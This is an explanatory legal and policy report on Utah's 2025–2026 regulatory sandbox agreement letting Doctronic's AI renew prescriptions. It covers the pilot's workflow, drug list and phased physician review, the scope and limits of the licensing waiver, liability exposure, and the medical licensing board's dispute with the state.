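# Liability and Medical Licensure in Utah's AI Prescription Renewal Pilot

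## How the Utah pilot works

Doctronic is an American company that offers a free AI health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. In December 2025, its software began handling prescription renewals for people in Utah under a temporary waiver of state rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the country's first state-approved one in which an AI system legally takes part in the medical decision to renew a prescription.

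American law normally leaves prescribing to licensed professionals. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), states oversee the people who practice medicine, while the federal government has traditionally regulated the technology. Software that does part of a doctor's job doesn't fit neatly into either category, so there is dispute over who is responsible for a harmful renewal and whether the AI is practicing medicine. Much of that dispute depends on details such as when a doctor looks at the AI's decision and whose name goes on the prescription.

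Doctronic's software handles prescription renewals, which differ from refills. A doctor who prescribes a blood pressure drug usually authorizes several refills at the same time, and the pharmacist can dispense these without going back to the doctor. When the refills run out or the prescription expires, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorization to keep dispensing the same drug. Patients often discover this at the pharmacy counter, and the pharmacist then has to contact the doctor's office. The company, the state and the press often call renewals "refills", which makes the task sound more clerical than it is.

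### Who runs it

In 2024, the Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), which is part of the state's Department of Commerce. The Office can sign regulatory mitigation agreements, which the Utah Code defines as agreements that let a participant use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use. People in the field call such a scheme a regulatory sandbox.

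The Office can grant a waiver only if the head of the agency that regulates the activity also signs it. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing (the Division), which licenses and disciplines health professionals. The agreement is therefore between the Office, the Division and Doctronic. In it, the Division promises not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules for a limited time, subject to conditions.

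The Utah Medical Licensing Board (the Board), which advises the Division, is not a party to the pilot agreement. Doctronic promised in its proposal to share the pilot's performance results with the state medical board, but the Board learned of the agreement only afterwards. It complained about this in an April letter that called for the pilot's suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Office has since set up a joint working group with the Board. In July 2026 ABC News reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program.

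### One request, step by step

The workflow comes from Doctronic's own proposal. The signed text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), attaches that proposal as Schedule B and obliges the company to follow it. (The word "draft" stayed in the heading after the parties had signed.)

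For example, a patient may have run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Before the chatbot discusses the request, Doctronic must give its name and contact details, tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, and explain how it will use their data and how they can complain to the Office. The patient must acknowledge this information, then open a free account and verify their identity through an outside service. The proposal names CLEAR and ID.me as likely choices. The identity check comes early to stop anyone from collecting several renewals through different accounts.

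Next the patient photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Image recognition software reads the drug, dose and prescribing details, and compares the name on the label with the patient's verified identity. If the software cannot match them, the patient gets a refusal and an email address for technical support, but no referral to a doctor.

The prescription label may be out of date, so Doctronic checks for newer prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy and prescription records. If the patient's doctor raised the lisinopril dose last month and the photograph shows the old bottle, the system should find the newer prescription and pass the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

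If the records agree, the chatbot takes a medical history in eight parts:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route (by mouth, say, or as a cream);
2. the condition it is for;
3. whether it is working;
4. new side effects, or a change in how the patient responds to it;
5. all other drugs and supplements, to look for dangerous interactions;
6. recent changes in the patient's health, including whether they have had the laboratory tests that the drug calls for;
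7. allergies;
8. symptoms that bear on the drug or on the condition.

Much of this depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to disclose. The agreement does not require Doctronic to consult the records of the patient's regular doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to those records. The Office's slides for the Board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list "improved" requirements on records and continuity of care among the pilot's enhancements but give no details.

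The software then applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If it classifies the renewal as appropriate, it sends the prescription to the patient's chosen pharmacy, though in the pilot's first phase a doctor must review it first. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a human doctor. Triggers for escalation include clinical complexity beyond a preset threshold, conflicting information, and signs that the drug may be causing trouble. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. Doctronic had more than 100 doctors in Utah in its telehealth network when it wrote the proposal.

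Doctronic must label each renewal as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist, who is the last check, can send a doubtful one back to one of the company's doctors. Each prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician, the named prescriber. In the later phases, that physician does not have to see the request before it reaches the pharmacy. This matters a great deal legally because the named prescriber may not be the one who decided to renew the prescription.

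### What the AI may renew

The AI may authorize a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug, change a dose, alter the treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioids and many stimulants. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew the same drug before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth. It gives no specific number, leaving the limit to "the accepted standard of care" for each drug.

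Schedule C of the agreement lists the drugs that the AI may renew (the formulary). It has 192 numbered entries, although press accounts usually give 191 or "about 190". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later removed two drugs, butalbital (part of a combination headache pill) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeat), according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. That leaves 190 by the schedule's numbering.

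Most drugs on the list are ones a family doctor renews every day: statins, blood pressure pills, antidepressants, thyroid hormone, and birth control. The list ranges in risk from melatonin and vitamin E to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. It also includes drugs that people mostly take for a short time, such as benzonatate for a cough and ondansetron for nausea, although the state presented the pilot as a service for chronic conditions. It excludes short-term antibiotics (HLTH, 2026) and injectables. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said the company left out injectables for safety. He hopes to add more diabetes drugs and GLP-1s, the class that includes the new weight-loss drugs, once the system has proved safe.

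The agreement sets no fee for a renewal, but early reports put the price at $4. The only price in the agreement is $39, for a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors.

### The three phases

The pilot loosens human review in three phases. In Phase One, which covers the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every AI decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every decision, but only after the renewal is sent, so a patient may already have the pills when a physician finds a mistake. In Phase Three, physicians review 5-10% of renewals each month, so at least 90% of the renewals the AI approves could go out without a physician ever seeing them. This phase also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. In all three phases, another AI system is supposed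 to check every patient conversation.

Published accounts differ on these numbers. Fierce Healthcare described Phase Two as a 10% sample, but under the signed text physicians review every case. In *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), the law firm Hooper Lundy wrote in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed text sets the number at 250 patients in total and does not mention drug classes.

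An amendment described in the Office's FAQ has since brought the agreement closer to the law firm's version on this last point. Each group of medications now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if those are the groups, Phase One would include 2,250 prescriptions before the last class left it. The pilot can also be in two phases at once. For example, a common class such as heart drugs might reach Phase Two while doctors are still checking every eye drop renewal.

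Reaching the number is not enough, because the Office must also approve the move. The criteria for approval are less definite. The signed agreement lists Phase One measures, including how often the AI approves a request, how often the reviewing physician agrees, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault, but it sets no passing score for any of them.

### From signing to expiry

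The parties signed the agreement on October 23 and 24, 2025, and it runs for 12 months from signing. The pilot began in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

Progress has been slower than the announcement suggested. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, about three months after launch, the Office had two monthly reports from the company and no reports of serious safety incidents, and every request still needed a clinician's authorization. In its reply to the Board's letter, the state also stressed that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). In May the state published results for the first five months, in which physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. On July 6 ABC News reported that doctors were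 still reviewing all orders and that Doctronic expected to switch to full automation soon.

The available sources do not establish whether the pilot continued past its first year. The agreement allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to 12 months, at least 30 days before the term ended, and required the Office to respond before the end of the term. The Office now describes state law as allowing up to two extensions. Its FAQ covers pilots that the state announced on October 5, 2026, but still lists October 2026 as the end of Doctronic's term and describes any continuation as a decision for the Office to make. It mentions neither an extension nor a move to Phase Two. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among Utah's pilots on October 9, two weeks before the term was due to end.

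An extension remains unconfirmed, and the last confirmed phase is Phase One, in July. If the Office did not extend the agreement, the waiver ended in late October and the ordinary licensing rules apply again to any renewal the AI authorizes.

### The pilots that followed

Utah has meanwhile approved other pilots. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (April 2026) reported an agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic whose AI renews stable patients' prescriptions, such as those for common anxiety and depression drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* sets out phases like Doctronic's, with 250 requests, then 1,000, then monthly samples.

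Three more pilots followed in October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draw up care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla Health's may diagnose acne and issue a first prescription. Nolla will introduce this in three stages, according to *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026). The state limits Nolla to adults with milder acne and to creams and gels, and at first two physicians must independently approve each prescription. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that all three new pilots could eventually run without human review.

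Utah's two big hospital systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, signed contracts with the Office at the same time to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The Office lists neither among the participants whose AI renews or issues prescriptions. In its slides for the Board, the Office asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals, so more pilots may follow.

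## What Utah's agreement waives and what it leaves in force

The agreement between the Office, the Division and Doctronic is a narrow waiver. Only the Division gives anything up, and its promise covers only Doctronic and a small group of the company's clinicians. An injured patient can still sue, and federal law and most state law apply as before.

### The statute behind it

The Legislature made such agreements possible in 2024 with SB 149. According to the Legislature's summary, the bill allows temporary relief from regulation during AI pilots and creates liability for uses of AI that break consumer protection law and aren't properly disclosed.

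The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the Office grant "regulatory mitigation" to a company for a limited time. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run its pilot and a plan to monitor the risks. It must also show that the potential benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks from "mitigated enforcement of regulations". That phrase suggests the Legislature was thinking more of softer enforcement than of changing the rules. According to the National Law Review, the Office had already used this power for ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and for Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions.

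Doctronic signed its agreement under the 2024 wording, which defined mitigation by listing what an agreement could settle: when a company must pay restitution to users, how long it has to fix a problem before penalties, any reduced civil fines, and "other terms" tailored to the technology. The Division went further than reducing fines or allowing extra time and agreed not to enforce the covered rules at all. The legal basis for that must be the "other terms" item. Section 13-72-302(6), which the agreement cites, gives this reading some support. It kept companies subject to every requirement that their agreement did not expressly waive or modify, which implies that an agreement can waive some requirements.

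The Legislature has since given this power a firmer legal basis. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) redefined a mitigation agreement as one that "permits" a company to use AI despite a law that might prevent it. The amendments also require the Office to audit each pilot regularly, and they created the joint interpretation agreement, in which agencies clarify how an existing law applies to an AI product instead of setting the law aside. These changes took effect on May 6, 2026, when the Doctronic agreement was six months old.

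### What the Division agreed not to enforce

The waiver consists of five clauses, A to E, in section 15 of the text that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published. Clause A permits Doctronic to have its AI authorize renewals and send them to Utah-licensed pharmacists, as long as the patient lives in Utah and has a verified prescription. It does not cover a renewal for an out-of-state tourist who runs out of blood pressure pills in Moab.

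In clause B, the Division agrees not to take enforcement action over the renewals that Doctronic's software authorizes, "so long as Participant abides by the terms of this Agreement". The software has no medical license, and section 58-1-501 of the Utah Code, *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*, defines "unlawful conduct" to include practicing a licensed profession, or trying to, without a license. A regulator might therefore treat each renewal as a violation.

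That condition is demanding because the terms include the whole safety protocol in Doctronic's proposal. If the AI renews a drug that isn't on the formulary, or Doctronic sends a Phase One renewal to the pharmacy before a doctor has reviewed it, clause B, read literally, immediately stops protecting the company. But section 6(J) sets out a slower process. When Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office may demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If Doctronic can't produce an adequate plan, the agreement ends, and "thereafter" the Division may use its normal remedies.

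The agreement doesn't reconcile the two provisions, and the statute allows the stricter reading. FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* reproduces the text in force at the signing, under which a company that broke the terms of its agreement could face immediate removal and "all applicable civil and criminal penalties".

Clause B is also unclear about what happens after the agreement ends. The Division forgoes enforcement "during the period specified in section 2", meaning the 12-month term. If that period refers to when a renewal takes place, a renewal from February 2026 is permanently protected. But it could instead refer to how long the Division must refrain from enforcement, and then the Division could in theory pursue that same renewal once the term is over. The first reading seems more likely, since few companies would accept a promise that let the regulator punish them a year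 later for something it had allowed. The ambiguity matters more if the agreement did lapse in October.

The Division makes a similar promise about telehealth rules in clause C, as long as the AI meets the duties of a telehealth provider as modified by section 16 of the agreement.

Clause E limits the waiver to renewals, so it does not cover Doctronic's general health chatbot or its video visits. A single conversation may go beyond the waiver. For example, a patient renewing a thyroid drug might mention a new rash. The AI can consider the rash when deciding whether to renew the prescription or call in a doctor. If it also diagnoses the rash and suggests a treatment, the waiver does not cover that advice.

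### Which doctors clause D protects

Clause D, the hardest of the five to apply, covers the human clinicians. Without it, a doctor whose name appears on renewals for patients they have never met would have good reason to worry. Under the Utah rule reproduced in Pocket Law's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*, a clinician commits unprofessional conduct by prescribing without first obtaining enough information to establish a diagnosis and to identify underlying conditions and reasons not to give the treatment. People who break the conduct rules are also "strictly liable" in the Division's proceedings, so the Division doesn't have to show carelessness or intent to harm.

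The Division agrees in clause D not to enforce this rule, or the conduct codes of the individual health professions, against a provider who works for Doctronic. There are two conditions:

- the provider relies on the AI and helps renew the prescription "solely by being the named prescriber", and the waiver covers "solely" that action;
- the provider "does not interact directly with a patient or other health care provider".

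The list of conduct codes contains two misprints. It cites sections 59-67-502 and 59-70a-503, but the document's links lead to Title 58, which governs the licensed professions. The first is the code for physicians, which Counsel Stack's *Unprofessional conduct* (2026) reproduces under its correct number, 58-67-502. A court would almost certainly treat these as typing errors.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Division and the Office described the Phase One doctor as both reviewing and approving each renewal. A doctor who does that is not "solely" the named prescriber, so clause D, on its plain wording, does not protect the Phase One doctor.

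A more generous reading, which would also protect doctors who review renewals in Phase One, would require ignoring the word "solely", which the drafters used twice. There is still a case for it. A reviewing doctor does rely on the AI, since its interview may supply most of what the doctor knows about the patient. The parties also wrote Phase One into the same agreement, and it would be odd for them to require doctors to review renewals and then leave them exposed for doing it.

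The Phase One doctor may not need much protection, because they hold a license and make the final decision, as in ordinary prescribing. The remaining risk is that the AI's interview didn't gather enough information to prescribe on. If the Division thought it hadn't, clause D would probably not prevent discipline against the doctor who approved the renewal.

In the later phases, Clause D gives doctors the most protection for renewals they don't review. Suppose that in Phase Three a doctor's name goes on 100 renewals in a month, and the doctor later checks seven of them as part of the monthly sample. Clause D covers the use of the doctor's name on all 100, but probably not the quality of the seven reviews, because reviewing is a separate action. If the doctor overlooked an obvious mistake in one of the seven, the Division could discipline them for that, but not for the 93 renewals they never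 looked at.

When a pharmacist escalates a renewal, the doctor who takes the call is in an even weaker position, because the doctor is interacting directly with the pharmacist. The doctor could argue that a pharmacist is not a "health care provider", a term that clause D leaves undefined. But that argument looks weak, because section 16 of the agreement uses the definition from federal health privacy rules, which is broad enough to include people who dispense prescription drugs.

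Clause D also leaves unclear how much protection the doctor loses by taking the call, because it does not limit the forbidden contact to the renewal in question. Under a literal reading, a Doctronic doctor who sees any patient by video would lose protection for every renewal in their name. The parties probably meant only contact about the particular renewal, since the company's doctors belong to a telehealth network and seeing patients is their job.

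The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that Utah's approach lets clinicians take part "without risking their licenses". This is roughly true for doctors who only lend their names to the pilot. It is doubtful for doctors who review renewals or take calls, whom the pilot depends on to catch the AI's mistakes.

By contrast, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ understates the waiver by describing the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched". The standards remain in the Utah Code, but the Division has agreed not to enforce several of them against the named prescriber.

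### What stays in force

Under section 4(D) of the agreement text from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic remains subject to all federal, state and local law that the agreement doesn't expressly waive, including any changes during the pilot. Other provisions repeat this for privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure law. Doctronic must also obtain any other permit its work requires, so the Division's signature does not replace another agency's approval.

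Under section 4(D), the agreement also does not waive or modify the legal remedies of people harmed by the AI, the wider public, or the state and its political subdivisions "other than the Division". Section 6(B)(3) confirms that an injured user or third party may seek "any legally available remedy" from Doctronic. That section mentions only the company, but section 4(D) is not limited to remedies against Doctronic, so a patient could also sue a named prescriber whom clause D protects from discipline.

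These provisions preserve existing claims without creating new ones. If Utah's courts decided that a patient had no valid claim against a software company, the agreement would not give the patient one. It also has no compensation fund or restitution terms, although the 2024 statute listed restitution among the matters an agreement could settle.

The agreement does more to protect the state. In section 8, Doctronic agrees to hold the Office, the Division, and their officers and employees harmless from claims, losses and expenses that arise from its work under the waiver. For example, if a patient sued the Division for allowing the pilot, Doctronic would have to bear the cost. Under a Utah statute, the state is also not responsible for claims arising from a company's involvement in the program. In 2026 the Legislature extended this protection to anything a company does in accordance with its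 agreement.

Section 8 doesn't mention doctors, so a named prescriber who wants Doctronic to pay for a lawsuit needs a separate contract with the company. The state is protected only up to the amount Doctronic can pay. The agreement requires the company to have the "financial resources" to deploy its AI responsibly but gives no figure.

Either the Office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic loses its protection as soon as the notice arrives. By statute, the company has no property right in taking part, which would make a cancellation hard to fight in court.

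Section 10, the termination clause, does not give the Division the same right, even though the Division is the agency that agreed not to enforce its rules. If the Division lost confidence in the pilot, it would have to persuade the Office to act. The Office could respond without ending the pilot, since Doctronic must follow any further safeguards the Office prescribes. For instance, the Office could order doctors to keep reviewing every renewal for blood thinners.

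### Non-enforcement is not immunity

A regulator that promises not to enforce a rule leaves the rule in place and binds only itself. Immunity from suit, where the law grants it, binds the courts, so a judge must dismiss an injured person's claim even if the evidence is strong. The Utah Legislature did not give companies in the program this immunity in 2024 or in the 2026 amendments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy likewise says its agreements apply "strictly to state administrative enforcement" and are not a "liability shield".

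The AI could renew a patient's rivaroxaban, taken to prevent blood clots, without detecting that the patient recently started another drug that makes bleeding more likely. If the patient is then hospitalized with a serious bleed, the Division may not fine Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company kept to the agreement's terms. The Division also may not discipline the named prescriber if they did nothing in the case beyond lending their name. The patient can still sue both, and the outcome would depend on malpractice and product liability law, which the agreement does not change.

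At trial, Doctronic might still cite the waiver in clause A to show that it acted with the state's permission. The patient's lawyer would answer that the agreement and the statute both disclaim any state endorsement or approval of the company's AI. The patient's argument seems stronger, because permission to run a service is weak evidence that the company ran it carefully, just as a driver's license is no defense to a claim of careless driving.

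### Whether the promise binds prosecutors

Practicing medicine without a license is also a crime in Utah. LegalFix's *Penalties and administrative actions for unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2019) reproduces section 58-67-503 of the Utah Code, under which anyone who violates the unlawful conduct rules is guilty of a third degree felony. A separate subsection allows the Division to impose administrative penalties for the same conduct. FindLaw's text of the parallel law for osteopathic physicians, current as of January 2025, also provides for both kinds of penalty. One act can therefore lead to a fine from the Division, a criminal charge, or both.

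On the agreement's wording, prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. No prosecutor signed it, and in clause B only the Division agrees to forgo enforcement. County attorneys and the attorney general give the Division's director legal help in collecting unpaid penalties, according to FindLaw's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*, but they hold separate offices. Section 4(D) supports this reading because it preserves the remedies of the state and its political subdivisions, which include counties.

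Doctronic would have a serious defense, however. Clause A contains a promise not to take enforcement action, but it also provides that the company "may" authorize renewals with its AI. The statute allows an agreement to waive legal requirements, and since May 2026 it has defined these agreements as ones that permit the use of AI despite a conflicting law. If the state validly permitted the renewals, they were arguably never unlawful, so there is no crime to charge. A court would also have reason to find it unfair to convict a company for doing what two state agencies had agreed to in writing.

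Clause B weakens this defense, because the Division would not have needed to promise not to punish the renewals if clause A had already made them lawful. A prosecutor would raise this point, but it doesn't defeat the defense, since lawyers often include overlapping protections out of caution. The defense is also somewhat weaker for renewals before May 6, 2026, because the statute did not yet define these agreements as permission to use AI. The named prescribers face less risk under the felony provision because they hold their own licenses.

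The Division's promise probably does not bind prosecutors, but a company that kept to its terms would be hard to convict. A prosecution over routine renewals seems unlikely. The risk of prosecution would be greater if Doctronic broke the agreement, for example by skipping a required review, and a patient then suffered serious harm. The company could no longer rely on clause B, and it would struggle to argue that the state had permitted the breach.

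## The case for the pilot and the case for stopping it

The pilot's supporters and opponents agree on more than their public exchange suggests. Both want to explore AI in medicine, and even Doctronic accepts that it must earn the right to work without a doctor's approval. They disagree about whether the state should have given Doctronic a way to earn that right, and whether the officials who did so were the right people to decide.

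### Why the company and the state want it

Doctronic's argument starts with people who stop taking their medicine. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs the health system $100 billion. Someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and can't see a doctor for two weeks also faces a risk, though one that doesn't need a regulator's approval. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Pavelle and co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a vascular surgeon, wrote that "the status quo is the biggest risk". They compare the AI with a patient going without medication, rather than with a careful doctor who has plenty of time.

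Those figures cover every kind of missed medication, so faster renewals could prevent only part of the harm. Pavelle puts that part at about 30%. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), the 30% is the share of the cost that comes from people being unable to get a renewal, but in the Fierce Healthcare interview it also included people who can't afford the drug. A quick renewal doesn't help them. Some of Doctronic's users would also have got a renewal from their own doctor a few days later anyway.

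State officials talk more about cost and access. Nolan (2026) reports in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that Margaret Busse, who runs the Department of Commerce, hopes the pilot will show where AI can be used responsibly in "low-risk interactions in medicine". Officials also expect it to ease the burden on doctors, particularly in rural areas, where clinicians are already overstretched. Pavelle says a renewal almost always takes less than 30 minutes from the start of the chat to the pharmacy.

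Supporters also regard most renewals as low risk because the patient has taken the drug before and a clinician has already judged it suitable. N. Lance Downing, a practicing physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that this wasn't "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes routine renewals as repetitive administrative work that slows clinics down. If a busy clinic approves a renewal after a glance at the chart, the AI's eight-part interview could be more thorough, although the AI may not have the chart.

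Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulators risk getting stuck because regulation moves slowly, and that companies shouldn't have to wait years for the government "to figure itself out". A small trial gives lawmakers evidence before they write permanent rules. The Utah pilot starts with a doctor checking every decision, and the Office can cancel it at any time. Doctronic says it has accepted legal responsibility for the AI by buying malpractice insurance that covers it.

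Being able to cancel the agreement protects the state better than patients, since cancelling can't undo a stroke or a serious bleed. The case for the pilot therefore depends heavily on Phase One catching mistakes before they reach patients. State Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the 2024 law, said in the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". That principle fits Phase One but is hard to reconcile with Phase Three, in which no doctor would see most renewals.

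Doctronic plans to go beyond renewals. Its founders have talked about first prescriptions for conditions such as strep throat and recurrent urinary tract infections, and Oskowitz told the Associated Press that AI could let doctors manage thousands more patients than they do today. Supporters see this as a way for a country short of primary care doctors to treat everyone. Opponents object to the pilot because of these plans, even though a doctor approves every prescription for now.

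### The Board's letter

In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, including eight physicians and three physician assistants. Two of the three who didn't sign represent the public.

The Board argued on clinical grounds that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". The prescriber has to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this reassessment, the Board wrote, patients may stay on outdated or less effective treatment for months or years.

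A patient taking lisinopril may feel well even when a blood test would show a dangerous rise in potassium. Doctronic's AI asks whether the patient has had the necessary tests, but a doctor with the chart can read the results. The doctor can also lower the dose or switch the drug, while the AI can only approve the existing prescription, decline it or pass the case to someone else.

The Board was using "refill" to mean a renewal. Its argument is stronger for renewals, because the end of the old authorization brings the patient back to the doctor's attention. Taken literally, the claim is too broad, since ordinary refills involve no reassessment.

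The Board also complained that it learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It dated the agreement January 6, when the state announced it, but the parties had signed in October, so the state had several weeks before launch in which it could have told the Board. Board chair Alan Smith, a family physician, told the Associated Press that members found out from news reports. Speaking only for himself, Smith summed up the state's message as "you don't have a say in it".

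The letter is weaker on evidence. The Board cited no patient the pilot had harmed, and it offered no support for its claim that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety. The Board didn't oppose AI in principle, and it offered to work with the Office on using it safely. Its main point was that people with medical training should review such pilots before they start.

### Doctors' groups and Public Citizen

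The American Medical Association, a national organization of doctors, objected within days of the January announcement. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune that patients are at risk whenever anyone makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight". His argument applies even if the AI is usually accurate, because a small error rate can harm many people if enough of them use the system, and routine care still requires someone who can recognize when a case isn't routine.

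In June, delegates at the AMA's annual meeting made it official policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Whyte then applied this policy to Utah in a Salt Lake Tribune op-ed, arguing that physicians must be able to trust that these systems "have been rigorously evaluated" before they enter patient care (quoted in Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Doctronic could in principle meet that demand for evaluation, but it would have to give up Phase Three to comply with the AMA's policy.

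In a letter to the Board on June 25, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair, with physician oversight and a system for reporting harm. The letter didn't ask the state to stop the pilot. It argued that a high rate of agreement between the AI and its reviewers isn't enough, and that researchers should also check whether the AI misses important clinical problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals.

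On May 13, the national consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the Board's call for suspension in a letter to Boyd. It argued that little independent evidence exists on how such systems perform in real prescribing, and that calling software an "AI doctor" misleads patients about what they are getting. It also asked for records showing what information the AI used, what it recommended and how a clinician responded.

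Public Citizen's most useful argument is that doctors in a busy workplace may be pressured to approve the AI's recommendations quickly, and their review can become a formality. The American College of Physicians also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much. The state is using doctors' agreement with the AI to judge whether the AI can renew prescriptions without them, so if doctors defer to it, the results will make it look safer than it is. Doctronic's reviewers did ask for more information on about one in eleven of the renewals the AI recommended, so they weren't approving everything.

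Public Citizen's argument about who should decide is less convincing. It describes a technology office overriding medical experts, but the Division, which licenses Utah's doctors, also signed the agreement. The director of Public Citizen's health research group writes in *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2026) that medical boards, "not commerce departments", should make these decisions. The Division is itself part of the Department of Commerce, and the dispute is partly between this licensing agency and its own medical advisers.

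### The state's reply

On April 21, the day after the Board's letter, Division director Mark Steinagel and Boyd refused to suspend the pilot. They wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

They answered the complaint that nobody with medical training had vetted the pilot by saying that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and suggested many changes, some of which the state adopted. They didn't name the reviewers. They also didn't dispute that the state had left the Board out, but they promised to involve it more in future.

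On the clinical argument, they pointed to the agreement's safeguards, including the AI's medical interview, the limits on what it may renew and the rules for escalating cases. They added that when the AI and a reviewing doctor disagree, additional reviewers rate the risk with an academic scoring method.

These safeguards address much of the Board's concern about Phase One. They offer less protection in the later phases, where the AI would have to recognize complex cases on its own. Steinagel and Boyd wrote that the AI must show "consistent safety" before the pilot moves on, but did not say how this would be measured.

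They rejected the suggestion of financial motives, writing that the state has no interest in any company's profits. Their response doesn't address Doctronic, which does have a financial interest in approving renewals. Downing raised a related question about companies that sell refill software to insurers as well as to patients, asking whether the software prioritizes the patient's health or the insurer's spending on drugs.

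Steinagel and Boyd also reminded the Board that it serves "in an advisory capacity". The Board can recommend a suspension but can't order one. They invited it to review the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest medical specialists who could help.

In a footnote, they argued that the Board could issue a letter like this one only through a public meeting, because Utah's Open and Public Meetings Act requires public bodies to deliberate and take action openly. This objection does not concern the AI's safety. It was also awkward to make, because the Board's own complaint was that the state had acted without telling it.

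### From the letter to a working group

The Board dealt with the procedural objection at its next meeting, on May 21. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), an assistant attorney general explained the open meetings law, and James Sutton, one of the physician assistants, asked for a vote on the letter that day. The members present ratified it unanimously and entered it into the record. Both public members attended and explained why they hadn't signed the letter, but the minutes don't give their reasons. The vote made the call for suspension a formal act of the Board, which answers most of the state's objection.

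By then the Office had begun to change the pilot. The State of Utah's slides for the Board list an independent check of the company's data, new terms to clarify liability and the removal of one drug from the formulary. The pilot had continued despite the Board's letter, but some of these changes addressed concerns the Board and other critics had raised.

On June 18 the Utah Medical Board held a longer session with the Office and outside experts. According to the minutes, Mark Staz of the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance treated AI as a tool to assist clinicians. The Federation had written no guidance for AI that acts on its own. Mark Sendak, who runs a health AI company and sits on the Office's advisory group, thought the sandbox model helped strike a balance. Sutton objected that the discussion had begun with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this".

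Most of the discussion was nonetheless about how to oversee the pilots. Members considered setting up a working group. According to the slides *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the group could examine what each AI proposes to do, review the evidence that the AI is competent, and follow problems that arise during the pilots. It would send its recommendations to the Board, which can itself only advise.

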